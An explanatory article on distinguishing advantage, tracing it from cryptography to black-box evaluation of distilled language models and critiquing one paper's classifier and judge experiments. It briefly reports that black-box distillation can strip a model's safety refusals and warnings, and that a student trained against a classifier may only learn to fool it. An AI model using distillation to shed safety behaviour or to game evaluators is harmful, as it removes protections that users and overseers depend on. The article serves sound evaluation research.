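# What a low distinguishing advantage can and cannot show in black-box tests of AI models

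## What a distinguishing advantage measures

A distinguishing advantage measures how much better than guessing a tester can tell two systems apart from their outputs. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the early 1980s to define exactly what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing. Evaluators now also use it to compare AI models, often with only black-box access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) or its internal states. Even if no tester can tell two models' answers apart, the models may still differ in ways that matter. The result alone therefore doesn't show that a distilled copy, a small model trained to imitate a large one, is a success, or that a company's API, the interface through which customers send prompts, runs the model the company advertises.

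How much of that conclusion holds depends on who did the testing, which prompts they used and how many. The definition already includes all three.

### The game

The definition takes the form of a guessing game between a challenger, who runs it, and a distinguisher (cryptographers say "adversary"), which may be a statistical test, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, gives a version for language models. One round goes like this:

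1. The challenger flips a fair coin in secret. The result picks system A or system B, and only that system answers for the rest of the round.
2. The distinguisher sends prompts, at most q of them. This limit is the query budget. The distinguisher may fix the prompts in advance or choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
3. The challenger passes back the hidden system's answer to each prompt.
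4. The distinguisher guesses which system it was.

The distinguishing advantage is then

advantage = |Pr(correct guess) − 1/2|.

The advantage runs from 0, for a distinguisher that is right half the time, to 0.5, for one that is always right. A distinguisher that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.10. The definition uses an absolute value because a distinguisher that is wrong 60% of the time is just as informative. Reversing its guesses would make them right 60% of the time. The coin must be fair because if system A supplied nine rounds in ten, a distinguisher that always guessed A would be right 90% of the time without reading the outputs.

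The probability is taken over everything random in the round: the secret coin, the models' sampling, any random choices by the distinguisher, and the prompts. The rule for drawing prompts, called the prompt distribution, is part of the setting, so the same distinguisher can have different advantages on coding and medical questions.

The query budget q is the number of prompts within a round, while n, used below, is the number of rounds an evaluator runs to estimate the distinguisher's accuracy. Increasing n makes the estimate of the advantage more precise, but increasing q changes the advantage itself, sometimes enormously.

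### A second convention, twice as large

Many cryptographers define advantage without mentioning correct guesses. They compare how often the distinguisher gives one particular verdict, say "A", in the two cases. Write a for the probability of that verdict when A is answering and b for its probability when B is answering. The advantage in this convention is |a − b|, and Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, defines it so. The two versions differ by a factor of two. The distinguisher is right when it says "A" to A or "B" to B, and each case comes up half the time, so

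Pr(correct) = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, use the same identity to convert between the two forms in a proof. An accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.10 in Hasan's convention and 0.20 in Karpman's. All figures here use Hasan's convention, in which the maximum advantage is 0.5. Comparisons across papers need to account for the convention each one uses, because the factor of two can turn a failed threshold into a passed one.

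### Where the idea comes from

In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set out to build an encryption scheme that hides all partial information about a message. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), uses a puzzle to show why this is hard. A sender wants to transmit a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that no eavesdropper can guess it correctly even 51% of the time. The sender could hide the bit at an agreed position in a random number and encrypt the number with a function that is hard to invert, but this obvious method can fail completely. For example, one such function raises a fixed number to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Nobody knows a fast way to recover x from the result, but a fast test reveals whether x is even or odd, so an eavesdropper can read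 a bit hidden in the last position.

So an eavesdropper's failure to recover the whole number is no evidence that the ciphertext reveals nothing. Goldwasser and Micali therefore set a stronger requirement, in which the eavesdropper knows that a ciphertext encodes one of two known messages. The scheme is secure if no eavesdropper with realistic computing power has "any advantage" in telling which message it encodes, and if it is infeasible to find a pair of messages for which this fails.

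The other usual starting point is Yao's *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions (Extended Abstract)* (1982). The companion idea is that a source of artificial random strings is good enough if every efficient test gives the same result about as often on its strings as on truly random ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali credit Yao with this definition in *How to Construct Random Functions*. A well-known theorem states that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when it passes all such tests, but Reyzin points out in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that the theorem does not appear in the 1982 paper people cite for it. As far as Reyzin knows, Yao found the proof later and never published it.

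In 1986 Goldreich and his co-authors extended the test from strings to functions. Their tester queries an unknown function at any points it chooses, then uses the values to judge whether the function is truly random or only a good imitation. This is the closest precedent for sending prompts to a hidden model, and they note the analogy with the Turing test themselves.

This work separated two meanings of "indistinguishable". Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage, and computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has almost none. For example, a program that stretches a random seed of 100 bits into a string of 200 bits can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings. A distinguisher with unlimited time could run the program on every seed, list the outputs and check whether the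 given string is on the list. It would almost never be wrong, so its advantage would be almost 0.5, the maximum. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, though nobody has proved it. If they do exist, then there are programs of this kind against which every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage once the seeds are long enough. Goldreich, in a survey of these ideas, describes the resulting notion of randomness as subjective to the capabilities of the observer.

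In cryptography, an advantage is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key or seed gets longer. This definition does not carry over to AI models, because a trained model has no comparable length to increase. An evaluator therefore has to give specific figures for the advantage, the number of prompts and the computing power. Hasan's definition includes a parameter for each.

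### The best possible guess from one answer

How well could an ideal distinguisher do? Suppose it sees a single answer, and knows the probability P(y) with which system A gives each possible answer y and the probability Q(y) with which system B does. The best it can do is name whichever system gives that answer more often. Since the coin is fair, its chance of being right is

½ Σ max(P(y), Q(y)),

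where the sum runs over all possible answers. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, and P and Q each add up to 1, so this becomes

½ + ½ · TV, where TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same event, such as "the answer is a refusal" or "the answer contains a semicolon". In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives the same result in terms of errors, showing that no test can have an error rate below (1 − TV)/2.

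For example, model A might refuse a prompt 30% of the time, give a short answer 50% of the time and give a long answer 20% of the time. Model B does so 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, and the texts are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is ½(0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. The best rule is to guess A after a refusal, guess B after a long answer and toss a coin after a short one. This rule is right 55% of the time, which matches the formula, and its advantage is 0.05, half the total variation distance.

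When a rule draws the prompts at random, the relevant distance is the average of the distances on the individual prompts. If two models have no possible answers in common on one prompt in a thousand and have identical answer distributions on the rest, their TV is 0.001, and the best advantage from a single answer is 0.0005.

No distinguisher can guess correctly from one answer with probability above ½ + ½ · TV. But an evaluator with black-box access does not know P and Q, and there are too many possible answers to estimate them by counting. Two batches of a thousand long answers will probably not share a single text, even if the same model wrote both, and the raw counts would then give a TV of 1 between a model and itself. This is why evaluators use distinguishers in practice. A classifier that has learned which features to look at needs far fewer samples than a full table of probabilities,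 but the evaluator then measures that classifier's advantage rather than the best possible one.

### Many answers instead of one

A tiny advantage from one answer can become a large one when the distinguisher sees more answers from the same hidden system. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.55. Their total variation distance is 0.05, so after one flip the best guess is right 52.5% of the time. After many flips, the best rule is to guess the biased coin if more than about 52.5% of the flips are heads. With 1,000 flips, the fair coin averages 500 heads and the biased one 550, each with a standard deviation of about 16. The cut-off of 525 is about 1.6 standard deviations from both averages, so the guess is right about 94% of the time.

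There is a limit to how fast this can go. For q independent samples, the total variation distance between the two systems is at most

1 − (1 − TV)^q.

Srivastava proves this by pairing the outputs. One output from each system can always be drawn jointly so that each keeps its own distribution and the two match with probability 1 − TV. Over q independent draws, all q pairs match with probability (1 − TV)^q. When they all match, the distinguisher receives the same evidence from either system and can only guess. For the two coins, the bound compares with the actual best performance as follows.

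| Flips (q) | Best accuracy | Advantage | Ceiling on accuracy from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 56% | 0.06 | 70% |
| 100 | 69% | 0.19 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.44 | practically 100% |

The coins stay well below the ceiling, but other pairs of systems reach it. For example, one model might behave exactly like another except that 5% of its answers contain a phrase the other never uses. TV is again 0.05, but the distinguisher only has to check whether the phrase appears. It reaches 94% accuracy with about 40 answers, compared with 1,000 flips for the coins.

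In the unfavourable case, about 1/TV² samples are enough. By the definition of TV, there is some event whose probability differs by TV between the two systems. A tester can count how often it happens in q samples and put the cut-off halfway between the two expected shares. The result is then wrong only if chance moves the observed share by more than TV/2. In a typical run, chance moves the share by at most about 1/(2√q), which equals TV/2 when q = 1/TV². For the coins that means 400 flips, which give an accuracy of about 84%. A few times as many make errors rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, in the form Srivastava gives, an average of q values between 0 and 1 strays more than t from its expectation with probability at most 2·exp(−2qt²). With t = TV/2 and q = 8/TV², the chance of an error is below 4%.

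The same counting works with a real, imperfect classifier. If it has an advantage of 0.025 on single answers, an evaluator can run it on 1,000 answers from the same source, count its classifications and get roughly the accuracy of the coin example. So a low advantage at q = 1 is very little evidence of how well someone could do with many answers. The samples do have to be independent, so a hundred repeats of one prompt count as one sample if the model always gives the same reply to it.

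### What a high value proves and a low one does not

Claims of indistinguishability usually concern a whole adversary class, such as every classifier up to a certain size or every program that finishes within an hour and sends at most 100 prompts. The advantage of the class is the advantage of its best member or, strictly, the supremum of its members' advantages, since there may be no single best member. Hasan notes that no experiment can try every member, and defines an empirical figure for experiments as the largest advantage among the few distinguishers that the evaluator trained.

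Sampling error aside, that figure is a lower bound on the class value, and it can fall short by any amount. A distinguisher that is reliably right 70% of the time shows that the two systems differ in what they deliver, even if other distinguishers later fail to tell them apart. If ten distinguishers are all right about 50% of the time, the systems may be alike, or all ten may have missed the difference. For example, a classifier that reads only the length of an answer has no advantage against two models whose answers are equally long, even if only one of them writes in French.

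A high distinguishing advantage needs checking because it may come from the experiment rather than the systems. If the prompts for the two systems come from slightly different lists, a classifier can learn to tell the lists apart. Hasan checks for this with a distinguisher that sees only the prompts. If it does better than chance, the prompts reveal which system received them.

Turning a low result into an upper bound takes knowledge of how the systems work. Goldwasser and Micali knew how their encryption scheme worked, and they used that knowledge to prove that anyone who could tell its ciphertexts apart could also solve a number theory problem that mathematicians believe is intractable. Their argument covers every efficient eavesdropper, including those nobody has thought of yet. An evaluator who has only the answers of two language models has no comparable knowledge to base a proof on.

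Sampling error is the easier part of the problem to handle. An evaluator has to estimate a distinguisher's true accuracy from its score over a limited number of rounds. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval extends about 0.14 to either side of the observed accuracy for 100 independent rounds, and about 0.014 for 10,000. An observed advantage of 0.02 from 100 rounds is therefore compatible with a true advantage of nearly 0.16. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Suppose a distinguisher's true accuracy is 55%, and the evaluator announces a difference only when pure guessing would produce a score that high less than 5% of the time. With 100 rounds, the distinguisher needs at least 59 correct guesses,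 and the power is about 24%, so about three in four such experiments would miss the difference. With 1,000 rounds, the power is about 93%. A report of no significant difference means little unless it also gives the test's power. Positive evidence that a difference is small requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference falls within a margin fixed beforehand.

An estimated advantage can also be too high. Because the estimate is an absolute value, chance can only push it up when the true advantage is zero. A distinguisher that guesses blindly for 100 rounds will show an advantage of about 0.04 on average. If an evaluator tries twenty such distinguishers on separate sets of 100 rounds and reports the highest advantage, it will typically be around 0.1. An evaluator who picks the strongest distinguisher should therefore measure it again on fresh rounds. More rounds shrink all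 of these errors, but they don't shrink the gap between the best distinguisher tried and the best one in the class, since even a very narrow interval around zero applies only to the distinguisher tested.

### Five meanings of "the same"

Even a perfect measurement would leave open what the two systems are supposed to share. People who say that two models are "the same" may mean any of five things:

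1. The models have the same weights.
2. They compute the same input-output function: for every possible prompt, each answer has the same probability under both.
3. They have the same output distribution on given prompts, such as those of a particular test suite.
4. They make the same decisions on those prompts, for example about what to refuse or when to advise seeing a doctor.
5. A named tester cannot tell them apart.

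Two models with the same weights compute the same function if they also share the same code, the same hidden instructions that the operator places before the user's prompt, and the same settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Models that compute the same function have the same output distribution on any set of prompts. If two models have the same output distribution on given prompts, they make each kind of decision equally often on those prompts, because the decision is read from the answer. No tester who sees only answers to those prompts can then do better than guessing which model produced them, whatever the tester's computing power. These last two results hold approximately when the output distributions are close. If the total variation distance on a prompt distribution is 0.01, the models' refusal rates there differ by at most 0.01, and no tester has an advantage above 0.005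 from one answer.

None of the implications holds in reverse. Reordering a neural network's internal units can change its weights without changing any of its outputs. Two models can agree on every prompt in a suite and differ on a prompt outside it. They can refuse exactly the same requests in different words. A named tester's failure to tell two models apart generally implies none of the other similarities. It implies that their output distributions on the given prompts are equal only if the tester is the best possible one, with no limit on computing, and its advantage on those prompts is exactly zero.

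Whether two models can be told apart and whether they make the same decisions are separate questions, and this is perhaps the most important point for safety. Hasan notes that a distilled copy may be easy to recognise by its wording while preserving every policy-relevant decision its teacher makes. A copy may also be close to its teacher in meaning but differ in its refusals or warnings, which a tester who attends to style can miss. Hasan therefore defines a separate game in which the distinguisher sees the prompt and a label for the decision, such as "refused" or "complied", instead of the text.

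Hasan's other measure for decisions, the share of prompts on which the two models' labels disagree, is harder to interpret when the models' answers vary randomly. If two models have identical output distributions and each refuses a certain prompt half the time, the labels of one answer drawn from each will disagree in half of all draws, although no tester could tell the models apart. Comparing a model with a second run of itself would show the same disagreement, so the rate for two different models is only meaningful when compared with that baseline.

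## A distilled model and its teacher

In black-box distillation, a developer sends prompts to a large model, the teacher, collects its answers and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. Companies do this to make a model cheaper to run, and outsiders can do it to copy a model whose weights they cannot get. Developers usually judge the student by how similar its answers are to the teacher's. Hasan argues that they should also measure whether a tester can tell the two models apart, and takes this measurement for two pairs of models. In these experiments, a low advantage is sometimes due to a poor tester rather than a good copy.

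### A definition with four parameters

Hasan calls a student (ε, q, t, A)-behaviourally indistinguishable from its teacher if no distinguisher in the class A that sends at most q prompts and stays within the computing budget t has an advantage above ε. The game is the one described earlier, with the teacher and the student as the two hidden systems. In symbols, the requirement is

sup Adv(D, q, t) ≤ ε, taken over all distinguishers D in A(q, t).

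For a trained classifier, t covers its architecture, its training procedure and the number of passes through the training data. The class A also depends on what a distinguisher sees, which could be the answer alone, the answer with its prompt, or answers from both models side by side. The definition depends just as much on the prompt distribution, which is not among the four parameters. A claim that a student is (0.05, 1, t, A)-indistinguishable from its teacher is therefore incomplete without the prompt distribution.

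The experiments are much narrower than the definition. Each classifier judges one answer at a time, and a language-model judge compares one pair of answers at a time, so every advantage in the paper is for a single prompt. These measurements can show that a student fails the definition for some ε, but not that the student meets it.

### Two model families and 5,000 prompts

The experiments use two teacher-student pairs, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Both teachers have 3 billion parameters, while the Qwen student has 0.5 billion and the Llama student has 1 billion. All four models had already learned to follow instructions, so the students could answer the prompts before any distillation. Hasan compares each teacher with its original student (the "base" student) and with the same student after training on the teacher's answers. The training uses LoRA, which keeps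 the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

The 5,000 prompts come from templates and fall into ten categories, including coding, summarising, ambiguous requests, requests with strict formatting rules, and "safety-boundary" prompts on medical, legal, privacy and similar subjects. The students trained on the teachers' answers to 4,000 of them, and the other 1,000 were used for testing. Hasan points out that the prompts do not represent what real users ask, so the measured advantages apply only to prompts of this kind. The training and test sets have the same proportion of each category, but one wording of a request can still be in the training set and another in the test set. A student may therefore look closer to its teacher on these 1,000 prompts than it would on requests that did not come from the same templates.

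Distillation succeeded by the usual measure, because it made both students' answers more similar in meaning to the teacher's. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the teacher's embedding and the student's. It rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama student.

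### Two classifiers, two verdicts

Statisticians were using classifiers to compare two sources well before anyone applied them to chatbots. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the standard method. The evaluator labels each sample with its source, shuffles the samples, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources have the same distribution, the number of correct guesses behaves like the number of heads in fair coin flips, so the evaluator can calculate how likely any score would be by chance.

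Hasan trained two classifiers in this way, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Both are 2019 language models that developers commonly adapt to classify text. Each received a prompt with one answer and predicted the answer's source. The table gives the average over three training runs that differed only in random seed, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. It also gives the AUC, a second measure of accuracy explained below.

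| Teacher compared with | DistilBERT accuracy | DistilBERT AUC | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base student | 0.778 ± 0.026 | 0.868 | 0.584 ± 0.119 | 0.656 |
| Qwen, distilled student | 0.598 ± 0.009 | 0.658 | 0.553 ± 0.045 | 0.594 |
| Llama, base student | 0.649 ± 0.022 | 0.702 | 0.657 ± 0.049 | 0.737 |
| Llama, distilled student | 0.545 ± 0.004 | 0.566 | 0.499 ± 0.001 | 0.527 |

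Distinguishing accuracy falls after distillation in every comparison, which is good evidence that the students became more like their teachers. The size of the remaining difference is much less certain. For the base Qwen student, DistilBERT has an advantage of 0.278 and RoBERTa only 0.084. An evaluator who had tried only RoBERTa might have concluded that this student, with a sixth of the teacher's parameters, already imitated the teacher fairly well before any distillation.

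RoBERTa's large spread on that pair suggests that its training failed in two of three runs. Two runs at 0.500 and one at about 0.752 would produce exactly the reported mean and spread. The AUC figures fit the same pattern, with two runs near 0.54 and one near 0.90. The paper doesn't report the individual runs, so this is only a reconstruction. If it is right, RoBERTa did about as well as DistilBERT in the run where its training worked.

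Failures of this kind are common. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) trained BERT, the model from which DistilBERT derives, 25 times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. They counted a run as failed if the classifier was no more accurate than one that always gives the most common label, which means 50% in a test with equal numbers of teacher and student answers. Failures became much more frequent when they cut the training data to 1,000 examples, but almost disappeared when they trained on those examples for as many steps as on the full data. In the failed runs, the lower layers of the network received almost no training signal. They saw the same thing in RoBERTa. These were the large versions of both models, and the smaller version of BERT was stable, so the risk depends on which version an evaluator picks. Failures still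 occur in more recent work. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset had an average accuracy of 0.697 with a spread of 0.139, and one of them never detected a positive case.

More data and a newer classifier also make models easier to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. On four models not yet trained to follow instructions, a classifier built on BERT was right 66.0% of the time and one built on the more recent LLM2vec 87.3%, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 training texts. With that much data, LLM2vec told pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes apart with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy. A simpler classifier in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified the right model family 80.4% of the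 time but the right individual model only 49.6% of the time. Closely related models are harder to tell apart, and a student trained on its teacher's answers is very closely related to the teacher.

Hasan's classifiers probably had far less training data. The paper does not give the sizes of their training and test sets, but the accuracies it reports for single categories fit a test on one fifth of the held-out prompts. For example, such a split would leave 24 answers in one category and 40 in another, and the reported accuracies of 0.542 and 0.575 match 13 and 23 correct guesses. The full split would be about 1,600 answers for training and 400 for testing. With 400 test answers, the 95% interval extends about 0.05 to either side of each accuracy. The ± figures in the table do not include this error, because they only measure variation between training runs. DistilBERT's advantage on the distilled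 Qwen student would then lie between about 0.05 and 0.15, and its advantage of 0.045 on the distilled Llama student would be compatible with zero.

### What an accuracy of 0.499 can hide

RoBERTa has an accuracy of 0.499 on the distilled Llama student, probably because it gave almost every answer the same label. Its accuracy differs by only about 0.001 across the three runs, whereas random guessing on 400 answers would vary by about 0.025 from run to run. Since half the answers come from each model, labeling them all the same way would produce an accuracy of 50% whether or not the models differ, so the score would not show that the student imitates its teacher perfectly.

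The AUC (area under the curve) helps to diagnose this. A classifier gives each answer a score, such as its estimate of the probability that the student wrote it, and the evaluator turns scores into verdicts with a cut-off, usually 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen student answer scores higher than a randomly chosen teacher answer, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the cut-off.

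Suppose a classifier gives teacher answers scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and student answers scores between 0.7 and 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, it attributes every answer to the student and has an accuracy of 50%. Its AUC is still 1, and moving the cut-off to 0.7 would make every classification correct. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss that the scores separate the two models.

RoBERTa learned very little about how to tell the distilled Llama student from its teacher. Its AUC on this pair is 0.527, so a poorly placed cut-off is at most a small part of the problem. If the two models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 52% at the best cut-off. With 200 answers from each model, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.03, so 0.527 by itself is not evidence of a difference. DistilBERT's AUC of 0.566 on the same pair is more than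 two standard errors above 0.5, which is moderate evidence that the models' answers differ.

Before distillation, RoBERTa could tell the base Llama student from its teacher with an accuracy of 0.657. Its failure after distillation therefore partly reflects how well the student copied the teacher, since a smaller difference is harder to learn. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from changes in the student and how much from the classifier's training.

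### A judge that sees both answers

The paper's other kind of tester is a language model acting as a judge. It receives a prompt and two answers, one from the teacher and one from the student, and has to pick the teacher's. Hasan ran this test only on the Qwen pair and used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, so that it would not be assessing models from its own family.

Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers before and after swapping their order. Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The direction of the bias can also differ between experiments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, which won on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge*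 (2026), on a different task, the same model mostly favoured the answer shown second. The bias was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and strong for Claude-Haiku-4.5. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's bias once and subtract it in later experiments.

To deal with this, Hasan showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept only the prompts on which it picked the same answer both times. On these prompts, the judge was right 65.8% of the time for the base student and 58.1% for the distilled one. Its advantage fell by about half, from 0.158 to 0.081.

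These headline figures leave out much of the data. The judge was consistent on 64.4% of prompts for the base student and 53.4% for the distilled one. A judge that guessed at random in each order would be consistent half the time.

The following figures are recalculated from the published numbers and do not appear in the paper, which also doesn't report how many prompts the judge saw. The rates are compatible with the judge having seen all 1,000 held-out prompts and given 534 consistent verdicts on the distilled student, 310 of them correct. The 95% interval for the advantage of 0.081 would then run from about 0.04 to 0.12. The rates are also compatible with 500 prompts, which would widen the interval to about 0.02 to 0.14. The drop from 0.158 to 0.081 is clearly larger than sampling error with 1,000 prompts, but only borderline with 500.

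The discarded prompts can be included by counting each as a coin flip, because a judge that picks the first answer in both orders, or the second in both, is right in exactly one of the two. Multiplying each student's figure by the share of prompts kept gives 0.534 × 0.081 = 0.043 for the distilled student and 0.644 × 0.158 = 0.102 for the base student. By this measure, distillation removed nearly 60% of the advantage instead of about half, because it made the judge less consistent as well as less accurate. Both measures are legitimate, but 0.081 describes the judge only on prompts where its choice doesn't depend on the order of the answers, while 0.043 describes its performance on a prompt drawn at random.

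On the base Qwen student, the pairwise judge's advantage was 0.158 even after the filtering, while DistilBERT reached 0.278 from single answers. Hasan treats the judge as the stronger kind of adversary because it sees both answers. This is right in principle, since an ideal tester's advantage can be up to twice as large with one answer from each model as with a single answer. The judge probably did worse because it had only a prompt and two answers, whereas DistilBERT was trained on labelled examples from both models. The judge had to guess what a teacher's answer looks like, perhaps by picking the better one.

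### From one prompt to a few hundred

A patient tester could find the difference between the models even though the judge's figure is low. Suppose the tester has two unlabelled chat windows, one connected to the Qwen teacher and the other to the distilled student for the whole session. The tester sends the same prompts to both and has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. They discard the inconsistent verdicts and go with the majority of the rest. Each consistent verdict is right with probability 0.581, so if the errors are independent, a majority of 101 such verdicts is right about 95% of the time. At the consistency rate in the paper, 101 verdicts take about 190 prompts.

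Independence is a reasonable assumption if the tester draws the prompts at random from the whole suite, but not if most of them come from one template, because the judge may make the same mistake on all of them. The figure of 0.581 is also an estimate. At the lower end of its interval, where the advantage is about 0.04, a majority of 101 would be right about 78% of the time, and 95% reliability would take about 440 consistent verdicts, or about 830 prompts. An ordinary API customer could still run that many. Small advantages add up, as with the biased coins, so an advantage of 0.081 at q = 1 does not support a claim of indistinguishability at q = 200.

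A tester who can also query the teacher openly would need far fewer prompts. The models in these experiments answered at a low temperature, a setting under which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word and so gives almost the same reply each time to the same prompt. The tester could therefore send the same prompt to the teacher and the hidden system and check whether the replies match word for word. A student with a similarity of 0.862 rarely reproduces a long answer exactly, so this tester would probably have an advantage close to 0.5 after a handful of prompts. None of the classifiers or judges in the paper could make this comparison. Hasan acknowledges that the paper does not cover every possible tester, and mentions human experts and classifiers that adapt their prompts as stronger candidates.

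### Small samples within categories

The quality of the student's copy may vary by category, which an overall figure would not show, so Hasan also reports classifier accuracy within each of the ten. For the distilled students, accuracy averaged across categories is 0.505 for Qwen and 0.507 for Llama, practically chance. The paper suggests that the differences found in the overall test may come from cues that build up across the whole set, or from a few kinds of prompt.

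A simpler explanation is that these classifiers did not learn. Of the 20 accuracies, 13 are exactly 0.500. If the split described above is right, each category had between 24 and 48 test answers, and a classifier that guessed at random would get exactly half of them right only about one time in eight. The chance of thirteen such results out of twenty would then be less than one in a million. A classifier that gives every answer the same label gets exactly half right every time. The combined Llama results also do not match either classifier's overall accuracy, so they probably come from separate classifiers, each trained on one category. Each would have had fewer than 200 training answers.

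The few values that differ from 0.500 are too imprecise to locate a difference. The highest for Qwen is 0.583 on safety-boundary prompts, which is consistent with 28 correct guesses out of 48, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.72. The pairwise judge, by contrast, was close to chance on safety-boundary prompts, and its advantage was highest on style and format, prompts with typos or rewordings, technical questions and coding. Formatting habits could plausibly survive distillation, but these data are only weak evidence of where the student does and does not differ from its teacher.

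Another comparison in the paper shows that a difference in percentages can come from only a few answers. Hasan tested whether a student learns more from prompts on which it disagrees most with its teacher than from a random selection. With 1,000 training prompts spread over the categories, selecting by disagreement improved the match in the use of bullet points from 0.942 to 0.971. Both values are consistent with a set of 69 prompts, in which case the gain was two answers. Hasan rightly does not rely on this gain and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. He also lists the small samples per category and the lack of confidence intervals as limitations.

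### What similarity scores miss

Despite these weaknesses, the method gives a result that is easier to interpret than a similarity score. If the classifier has learned properly, an accuracy of 50% means that it can't tell the student from the teacher. A similarity of 0.862 is hard to interpret without knowing what two answers from the same model would score. Sun and colleagues measured that baseline for several commercial chatbots using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Answers to the same prompt scored 0.499 on average when they came from two different models, and only 0.660 when they came from the same model. Even a perfect copy of the teacher could therefore score well below 1.

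Comparing answers by meaning also misses differences in presentation, because two answers can have almost the same embedding but different formatting. Sun and colleagues replaced all the words in the chatbots' answers with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Their classifier still identified the right chatbot out of five 73.1% of the time.

The evidence that the two measures disagree is weaker than the paper suggests. Across the four comparisons, DistilBERT's advantage falls each time similarity rises, so Hasan's data contain no student that looks closer to its teacher by one measure and further away by the other. The advantage does add an estimate of how distinguishable the student and teacher remain. A developer could not tell from a similarity of 0.862 alone that a small classifier can still identify the source of an answer about 60% of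 the time.

An independent experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the direction of the main result. They trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, which lowered a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. They compared two students of one teacher, whereas the main result compares a student with its teacher. In both experiments, training on shared text removed most of the difference but not all of it.

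Sun and colleagues also compared a Llama model with itself under different methods of picking the next word. Their classifier was right between 50.0% and 59.6% of the time, although the weights were identical, so the settings alone can produce an advantage of nearly 0.1. Hasan kept the settings for student and teacher the same "as far as possible". Testing each teacher against a second run of itself would show whether that was enough, and would make a result such as DistilBERT's 0.598 for distilled Qwen easier to interpret.

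Some developers already train students against a distinguisher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a classifier learns to separate teacher answers from student answers while the student learns to write answers that the classifier attributes to the teacher. This gives the student feedback on its own writing even though the teacher's word probabilities are hidden. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the feedback more stable by also training the classifier on answers from earlier versions of the student. A student trained this way should do well against its own classifier, since that was the goal of the training. An evaluator would need a separately trained distinguisher to find out whether the student has become more like the teacher or has only learned to get past that classifier.

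### Refusals and warnings

In a safety evaluation, a model's decisions matter more than its wording. Hasan's policy-level distinguishing advantage is a tester's advantage in the game described earlier when the tester sees a label for the model's decision instead of the text of its answer. The labels can record whether an answer refuses the request, includes a medical or legal warning, recommends seeing a professional or reveals private information.

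*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan, 2025) reports that distilling a medical model using only harmless prompts gave the student its teacher's abilities but not its safety behaviour.

Hasan defines the policy-level advantage but does not report a value for it. The closest measurement is refusal agreement, the share of prompts on which teacher and student either both refuse or both answer. As the number of randomly chosen training prompts for the Qwen student grew from 500 to 4,000, similarity rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863. Refusal agreement showed no clear trend, going from 0.861 to 0.878, down to 0.864 and up to 0.876. Consistent with this, the distilled students in the paper's examples reproduced formats such as JSON well but qualified their advice on sensitive subjects less consistently than their teachers did.

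Even an agreement as high as 0.876 may mean very little. The reported values are consistent with the full set of 1,000 test prompts, but not with the 120 safety-boundary prompts alone. If the teacher refused those 120 and answered the rest, a student that never refused would still agree with it on 88% of prompts. The distinguishing advantage has the same weakness. If that student were otherwise a perfect copy, even an ideal tester could recognise it only on the 12% of prompts that the teacher refuses and would have to guess on the rest. The tester's advantage on one random prompt would be 0.06, lower than the 0.081 measured for the distilled Qwen student, even though the hypothetical student would have lost all of its teacher's refusals.

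## Checking which model an API serves

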